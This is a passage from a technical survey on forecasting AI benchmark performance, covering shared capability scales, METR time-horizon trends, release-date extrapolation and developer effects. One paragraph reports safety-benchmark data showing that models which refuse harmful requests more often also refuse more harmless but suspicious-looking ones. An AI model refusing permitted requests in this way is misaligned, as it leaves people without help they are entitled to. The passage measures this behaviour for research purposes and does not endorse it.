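where N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The three b coefficients are the same for every family, so a single small model is enough to estimate the efficiency of a new one. The skills then determine the benchmark scores through weights and an S-shaped curve, much as in Ruan and colleagues' method. Sloth also treats parameters and tokens separately, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can have different skills even if their compute is equal.

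The conversion table roughly shows when a shared slope is reasonable. For Qwen1.5, the ratio of equivalent to actual compute stays between 1.5 and 2.2 across a 180-fold range of compute. Applying the 0.5B model's ratio to the 72B model gives a predicted GSM8K score of 24.7%, compared with 23.3% when the formula uses the 72B model's own benchmark scores. For Phi, the ratio falls from 103 to 27, and the same method would predict 25% for Phi-2 instead of 15%. Sloth might do better than this method on Phi-2, because most of the model's extra compute came from more training tokens and Sloth gives tokens their own coefficient.

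Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 families. For each family in turn, they held out all but the smallest model and predicted the performance of the larger ones. Sloth often had lower errors than alternatives such as a single compute curve for all families and a version of Ruan and colleagues' method adapted to unseen models. It also matched or beat a version that fitted every benchmark separately. Using shared skills therefore doesn't seem to lose much information, and it leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

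Sloth predicted some benchmarks nearly as well when it assumed that every family had the same efficiency, so knowing a model's family added little to knowing its scale. The results for individual skills suggest where the family matters more. The skill that Maia Polo and colleagues call "knowledge", which covers common-sense questions and basic science, depended strongly on the number of parameters and training tokens. "Instruction following" depended much more on whether the developer had instruction-tuned the model than on its scale. "Reasoning" rose mainly with model size, and instruction tuning sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

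Sloth can therefore predict a model's performance before anyone trains it, such as that of Llama 3 70B from its smaller relative. But it usually needs evaluation results from one model in the same family, along with the new model's parameter count and number of training tokens. When a developer releases its largest model first, or publishes neither number, outsiders can't use Sloth in this form.

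### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, which Ruan and colleagues had because they could run open models themselves. Tables for frontier models are full of gaps. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models score close to 100%, and nobody goes back to run every old model on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale built for this kind of data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced its basic formula:

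score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

In this formula, C_m is the capability of model m (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

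For example, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17%, 28% and 93%. With a slope of 1, GPT-4 would score 40% and GPT-5 only 66%.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This is enough because the benchmarks have models in common. If GPT-4 was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help to place both benchmarks on the same scale, along with all the other models tested on either.

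The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and refits the whole index as new data arrive, so an old model's value can shift slightly even without new tests of that model.

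On the logit scale, the formula becomes α_b (C_m − D_b), which is linear in capability. This is Ruan and colleagues' third equation with one capability instead of three. The important difference is that the ECI uses neither compute nor release date, so researchers can use it to study how capability changes with either one without assuming the answer.

A forecaster can also use the formula to estimate C_m from a few published scores, then predict the model's score on every other benchmark in the index. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures cover scores used in the fit, so they are not a backtest.

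In a more demanding check, Ho and colleagues used time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks used the same way. The combined scale evidently carries over, at least in part, to a different kind of measurement. Because the split was random, this isn't evidence about models beyond the existing range.

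Forecasts for new and very hard benchmarks need extra care, because most models still score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, its forecasts for them will tend to be too low.

### How closely benchmarks agree

A single scale works only if benchmarks rank models in similar ways. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a coding benchmark predicts how models rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as another mathematics benchmark does.

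Different sets of benchmarks produce similar overall scales. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how fast AI models lose value, built a capability index using different benchmarks from the ECI's, and the two indices have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent benchmark results, ranks 74 models in an order that has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's.

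These correlations are high partly because the models come from different years. GPT-2 is worse than a 2025 model at almost everything, so including both raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. A forecaster comparing models released within a few months of each other should expect lower correlations.

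*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the agreement between benchmarks is associated with release date. It used 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with an interval from −5 to 33 percentage points, but a common factor clearly remains after adjusting for release date.

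*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It used data from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu did, so the close match between their figures is not really independent confirmation.

### What more than one number adds

Zhu's study also compared ways to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, hiding one benchmark at a time. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A simple average of a model's other eleven scores explained 77%, and three separate factors calculated from those scores explained 81%. Most of the improvement came from having scores for the model at all, and using three numbers instead of one added much less.

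Even that small gain depends on the statistical method. It appeared with linear models, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The other economic benchmarks were also among the predictors, so the test doesn't show how well academic benchmarks alone would predict professional work.

A different test on the same data found evidence of only one capability. The test, parallel analysis, is a standard way to count factors. It keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. Zhu argues that both results can be right, because with 96 configurations a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from noise, but a smaller one can still improve predictions slightly. The prediction test is the relevant one for forecasting.

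*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using individual questions instead of total scores. It compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The best structure, with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, had an average error of 0.21 on hidden answers, compared with 0.23 for one general factor alone.

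Their results on model size are more useful to a forecaster. They estimated how consistently performance rises with size across architectures, contributors and types of post-training, on a scale where 1 means the slope is the same everywhere. The estimate was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores, which means the slope varied between contexts by nearly as much as its average value, and 0.97 for the general factor. Size therefore predicts general capability much more consistently than it predicts any one benchmark score. A forecaster who needs a benchmark score still has to convert from the general factor, which adds the benchmark's own factor back into the error.

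The number of dimensions depends on what the benchmarks measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and one factor explained only 47% of the variation. The best fit needed three factors, which together explained 77%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it answers harmless requests that look suspicious. A general capability score can't predict both kinds of benchmark well, because refusing more readily raises a model's score on one and lowers it on the other.

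### The "Claudiness" component

For ordinary capability benchmarks, the clearest sign of a second dimension is associated with one developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It fills in missing scores by averaging over similar models. The first component gives all the benchmarks positive weights of similar size and captures about half of the variance. Ruan and colleagues found 80%, and the share is probably lower here because recent models are more alike and the benchmarks are more varied.

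The second component is positive for some benchmarks and negative for others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | visual prediction in simple physics | −0.28 |
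| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |

A high value on this component means a model is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. When the analyst showed these weights to a colleague, the colleague replied, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the component could equally describe a contrast between the two developers' models.

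In a parallel analysis, this component was only slightly larger than chance would produce, and the rest looked like noise. Filling in missing scores could also have affected a pattern this weak. This analysis alone would be a poor reason to adjust a forecast.

Ho and colleagues found that the single-capability formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

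Epoch AI has since made these comparisons easier with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, and re-estimate a model's capability using only benchmarks in that domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The method scales every domain's index to rise at the same overall pace, so the indices can show a model's relative strengths but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

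Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied these indices to successive Claude models. Most generations did better on software than their general ECI would suggest, and this was still true of recent models in May 2026. Earlier models also did worse on mathematics, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap was less than one point. A forecaster could reasonably have raised a software prediction for the next Claude model. Lowering the mathematics prediction by the historical gap would by then have been a mistake. (How large such developer effects are in general is the subject of a later section.)

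### Whether general capability is "deep" or "contingent"

In its Claudiness analysis, Epoch AI also describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers work on all these abilities at once.

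Whether capability is deep or contingent affects how to forecast it. If it is deep, a model's general score should predict its performance even on tasks that no developer has trained for. If it is contingent, the general score predicts performance only on tasks that developers are working on, and for other tasks it helps to know what a particular developer has prioritised. Historical correlations between benchmarks can't settle the question, because they would appear in either case.

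Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The mathematics gap has since narrowed, which fits this reading if Anthropic has put more work into mathematics, but the change could have other causes. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also some evidence for the contingent reading, because they would need less such data if skills transferred freely. It is inconclusive, though, since training on specialised data might itself improve unrelated skills.

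A better test would give models an unusual task that was absent from their training and see whether general capability predicts the results. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so an informal collection of such tests would be misleading.

Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue even in a contingent world, as long as developers have the resources to work on everything. The shared scale would then still predict scores on most benchmarks, but it would fail for a developer that specialised. The ECI already has this weakness, since a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field.

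## Extrapolating capability over release dates

The methods in the last two sections require either facts about a new model's training or some of its benchmark scores. Before a release, outsiders often have neither, but they usually have a rough idea of when the model will come out. Many forecasters therefore plot capability against release date and extend the trend.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked how often public records would support a forecast based on compute instead of release dates. Costa audited 62 systems released up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (anyone can download them). Nineteen of the closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. All the open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a result on the current version of the time-horizon scale from METR, a non-profit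 that evaluates AI models. Only seven of the 62 systems had both.

Costa chose systems that were historically important or useful for the planned analysis, so we can't infer from these counts what share of all closed models lack a compute estimate. But in this sample the estimates are missing for the newest closed models, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases would also mix changes in compute with changes in data, algorithms and testing methods.

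### What a date trend contains

A simple model shows why dates can work without any compute figures. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency with which a training recipe uses it:

capability = k × (log C + log A)

If C and A each grow by a constant factor every year, their logarithms rise linearly over time, and so does capability. A forecaster can fit a line to capability over time without knowing C or A.

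The compute used in large training runs has historically doubled about every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If efficiency grew equally fast (an invented figure), effective compute would grow 6.3-fold a year. The trend in capability over release dates would look the same if compute grew 6.3-fold a year and efficiency didn't improve at all. If spending on compute then levelled off, the rate of progress would halve in the first case and fall to zero in the second.

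A date trend therefore combines growing budgets, more compute and better methods that spread between laboratories. It predicts well while their combined effect stays steady, but it can't separate them or show what would happen if one of them stalled. (A later section deals with how to recognise a break in the trend.)

### A backtest of six methods

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether release date or compute better predicts frontier performance (the best performance available at a given time or level of compute). Two of their six methods used a sigmoid to predict a benchmark score directly from release date or compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability with a straight line, then converted it to a benchmark score with a sigmoid.

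They tried two general measures, PC-1 and the Chatbot Arena Elo rating. PC-1 is the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' work. The Elo rating comes from a website where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models because they wanted to predict the best available performance. They fitted the sigmoid to all the models because they assumed that the link between capability and score is the same for strong and weak models.

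The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly released models. The researchers sorted the models by date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first using only the earlier ones. The root mean squared errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
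|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from release date, then benchmark score from PC-1. But Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts with the second-best method, which used Elo instead of PC-1, because nearly all public frontier models had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores needed to compute PC-1.

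Forecasts from release date were more accurate than forecasts from compute when the method included a general measure of capability, and about equally accurate when it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the best models for their date are not always the best for their compute, so the two columns can cover different models. There were also few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest is reasonable evidence that dates can replace compute over short periods, but it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

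### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The standard forecasts assumed a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The forecasts for better-elicited agents also used the highest public scores, which often relied on software tailored to the benchmark or on more inference compute.

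| Benchmark | Standard agent | Better-elicited agent | When the better-elicited agent reaches 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | no forecast |

For RE-Bench, they expected a standard agent to match the experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They had RE-Bench scores for only eight models.

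The SWE-bench forecast can be partially checked against scores from August 2025, five months before its target date. After the release of GPT-5, Aaron Staley put the best score at about 75% in a comment on tdo's forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). When Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast, a public agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%. A straight line on the logit scale from there to the forecast 87% in January 2026 passes through about 77% in early August. The forecast for better-elicited agents was therefore close to the actual score, and perhaps slightly high. Staley was pointing out that scores were well below the 85% predicted in the scenario *AI 2027* for the end of that month.

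The forecast for standard agents can't be checked against the same 75%, because scores depend too much on the agent software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, 29 points less than with the best public one. That gap is three times the average error of their chosen method in the backtest, and neither the model's release date nor its training compute can explain it. So a useful forecast has to specify how the evaluators will run the model.

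### Time horizons

Most benchmarks stop being useful for long-term trends once models score close to 100%. Time horizons, which Ho and colleagues used to check the ECI, have no fixed maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model should succeed at half the time.

METR gives each model software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks of different lengths, with six attempts at each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

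logit(chance of success) = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The human time is usually the geometric mean of the times paid professionals took in successful attempts, but for some tasks it is only an expert's estimate.

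A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it can fail at shorter tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the doubling time is T days, the forecast for d days later is

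future horizon = current horizon × 2^(d/T)

Small changes in T matter a great deal over a year, and T depends on which models and tasks go into the fit.

### How version 1.1 changed the trend

METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1 in January 2026. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed some confusing and faulty tasks and moved to different testing software, which had a relatively small effect on the results.

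METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Older models generally moved down and newer ones up. The two versions of GPT-4 in the comparison lost 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55%, rising from 138 to 214 minutes. This made the trend steeper:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
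| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figure since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR had no new measurements for the oldest models and reused the old measurements. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Costa measured the change in scale using seven systems tested on both versions. On logarithmic axes, the slope of new horizons against old ones was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing the old 165-day doubling time by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131. Nearly all of the apparent acceleration since 2023 could therefore come from the change in scale. Seven systems are too few to measure that change precisely, however, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change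 in slope would take about 31.

A forecaster who combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones might mistake part of this change for faster progress.

### The latest measurements

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compared the long-run trend with the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours.

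The size of this apparently large jump is uncertain, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours, the 131-day doubling time predicts about 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 196-day doubling time about 6.5. Both are inside the interval, so this result couldn't show which trend was right.

Analysis choices also matter more near the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

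METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, after adding much longer tasks. According to The Information's coverage (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

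A year earlier, the three version 1.1 doubling times would have given very different forecasts. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 gives about 18 hours a year later using the trend since 2019, about 35 using the trend since 2023, and about 87 using the trend since 2024. A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle forecast was closest. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed again in the meantime, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the starting date of the fit.

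### How reliable the time-horizon trend is

The growth rate of models' time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

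The growth rate is more stable because it isn't affected by an error that changes every task's time by the same factor. If all the human times were twice as long, every model's horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that depends on task length can distort the growth rate. For example, the measured doubling time could be wrong if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

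The time-horizon scale may also stretch or compress progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

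GPT-4o's horizon was about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so frontier models crossed most of this easy range between those two releases. This may be one reason the trend since 2024 looks so steep. If so, extending it would overestimate progress on longer tasks.

Even a reliable trend in horizons describes performance only on tasks like METR's. These tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people METR times have little prior context, so METR warns against treating the tasks as ordinary professional work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolated METR horizon with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

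Naam concludes that the METR trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 26.7-hour figure was converted from the ECI, not measured directly, and impossible tasks in the companies' data could lower their figures. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't use the benchmark trend to predict workplace performance without evidence that the two rise together. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

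### Estimating horizons without new human timings

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 had measured human times. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer these times from the results of AI models. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty b from a table of successes and failures, using logit(chance of success) = a × (θ − b). This is the ECI formula applied to individual tasks, with a as the slope.
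2. Use the tasks that METR has already timed to fit a straight line between b and the logarithm of human time.
3. Apply that line to tasks without human times, and to the models' abilities. A model's time horizon is the human time for a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

The line had an R² of 0.81 on METR's 170 original tasks, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. Liu and colleagues combined these tasks with others in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and professional work. They found that the horizon of the best model in each two-month period doubled about every six months.

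This agrees fairly well with METR's long-run figure of about 6.5 months and shows that the trend isn't limited to METR's tasks. But it is only partly independent, because the conversion to human time relies on METR's timings. The straight line also seems to conflict with Nguyen and Fithian's flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, but both results can be true, since a line can fit well across tasks lasting from seconds to many hours and still be wrong in the middle.

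BRIDGE makes it easier to add new benchmarks to the trend, but it can't measure the difficulty of tasks that no model can solve yet. Liu and colleagues excluded the Cybench challenges that no model had solved because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

### The best model at a date and a laboratory's next model

All these trends describe the best model available at a given time. They are less useful for predicting a particular release, because developers also release small, cheap models and some developers are well behind the leaders. The frontier advances more steadily than any one developer's models because a strong release from one developer can make up for a delay at another.

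In a separate test in their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues predicted all the models' scores, not just those on the frontier. Predictions from release date had the largest error, at 14.6 points, followed by those from compute at 10.2, Elo at 8.0 and PC-1 at 6.8. Elo and PC-1 are usually available only after a model's release. Of the two inputs a forecaster might have before then, compute was clearly better than release date for an arbitrary model, but it had no such advantage for frontier models.

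A forecaster can predict one laboratory's next model by adjusting the frontier trend for how far behind that laboratory usually is. The ECI suits this adjustment because its highest scores rose almost linearly from April 2024 to early 2026, by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month (R² 0.94). A model 5 points below the line is therefore four months behind. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a model four months behind would have had about half the frontier's horizon.

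Based on Epoch AI's scores up to February 2026, the following figures show how many months each laboratory's best model was behind the trend. A negative number means that the laboratory was ahead.

| Laboratory | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
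| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

The largest lags overstate how weak a laboratory's next model is likely to be. Between releases, a laboratory falls one month further behind the frontier trend every month, because the trend keeps rising. Anthropic's largest and smallest lags both occurred in February 2025, when a new model cut the gap from 7.1 months to 1.2. A forecaster who expected the new model to lag by 7.1 months would have been about 7 ECI points too low, while one who expected it to match the frontier trend would have been only 1.5 points too high.

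The smallest lags have the opposite problem, because they show each laboratory at its best. A laboratory's average lag on the day of a major release would be the most useful figure, and it lies somewhere between the two. Five laboratories had at least one model within two months of the trend or ahead of it, so the frontier forecast is a sensible starting point for their flagship models. Knowing the laboratory seems to help most for Meta, whose models were all at least five months behind the trend. The frontier forecast would have been at least 6 points too high for every one of them.

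These lags describe the past, and a laboratory can catch up or fall behind. They also depend on what the index measures. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta may have been further behind in general capability than on the index.

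## How much the developer and the individual model matter

A laboratory's models may lag behind the frontier trend because it has less compute than its rivals or because it uses its compute less effectively. Release dates are not enough to determine which. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

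### The regression

Their equation has four parts besides a constant:

logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

C is training compute, calculated as 6ND, and a score of zero corresponds to guessing. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, and there are three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The developer term has one value for each of ten major developers and three more for small, medium and large groups of other developers. The residual is what remains, and it is positive if a model scored higher than its compute, period and developer would predict.

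Since tenfold compute adds β = 0.79 to the log-odds, any other term can be converted into compute. An advantage of d log-odds is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(d/0.79)

Models from the last period have an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, which makes M about 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to reach the same score. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress, although it also includes improvements in training data that spread across the field.

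The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the four- to fivefold that Ho and colleagues estimated from the ECI, with intervals reaching from 1 or 2 up to 10. But the gain wasn't steady. The middle period's advantage was 0.70, slightly more than the last period's, so in the regression, all the progress came before mid-2024. A forecaster who assumed another 3.5-fold gain in the following year would be relying on an average of a large early gain and a later period with none.

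### Dividing up the variance

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variance in log-odds. It is hard to separate their contributions because they are correlated. For example, later models and OpenAI's models both tend to be larger. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R².

Suppose, with invented figures, that compute alone explains 40% of the variance, developer alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points when entered first and 20 when entered second, so its share is the average, 30 points. Developer adds 30 points when entered first and 10 when entered second, so its share is 20 points.

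Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 18% and the period 3%, leaving 47% unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%, the developer 14% and the period 5%, leaving 36% unexplained.

The unexplained share is large in the full sample partly because most of the models are variants of one another. The main data source was a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Where the amount of fine-tuning data was unknown, a variant got the same token count as its base model. The two then have the same compute figure, so compute can't explain any difference between their scores.

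Mertens and colleagues also split the major developers' models into two halves by compute. Their coefficients imply quite different slopes and efficiency gains in each sample:

| Sample | Models | Log-odds added by tenfold compute | Shared efficiency gain, first to last period | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold | 36% |
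| Major developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold | 32% |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold | 39% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to frontier models, and it has by far the shallowest slope. With a slope of 0.47, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 61%, while the full-sample slope of 0.79 would predict 69%. Some of the difference may come from errors in the compute figures for closed models, because random errors in a predictor flatten its slope. Either way, a forecaster can't be very confident that the full-sample slope applies to a new frontier model.

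The 51-fold gain is less dramatic than it looks, because dividing the period advantage by a shallow slope produces a very large compute equivalent. The advantage among large models was 0.80 log-odds, close to the full sample's 0.69.

### Developer effects

The developer terms measure each company's advantage over the group of small developers, after adjusting for compute and period:

| Developer | Advantage (log-odds) | Standard error | Equivalent compute multiplier |
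|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

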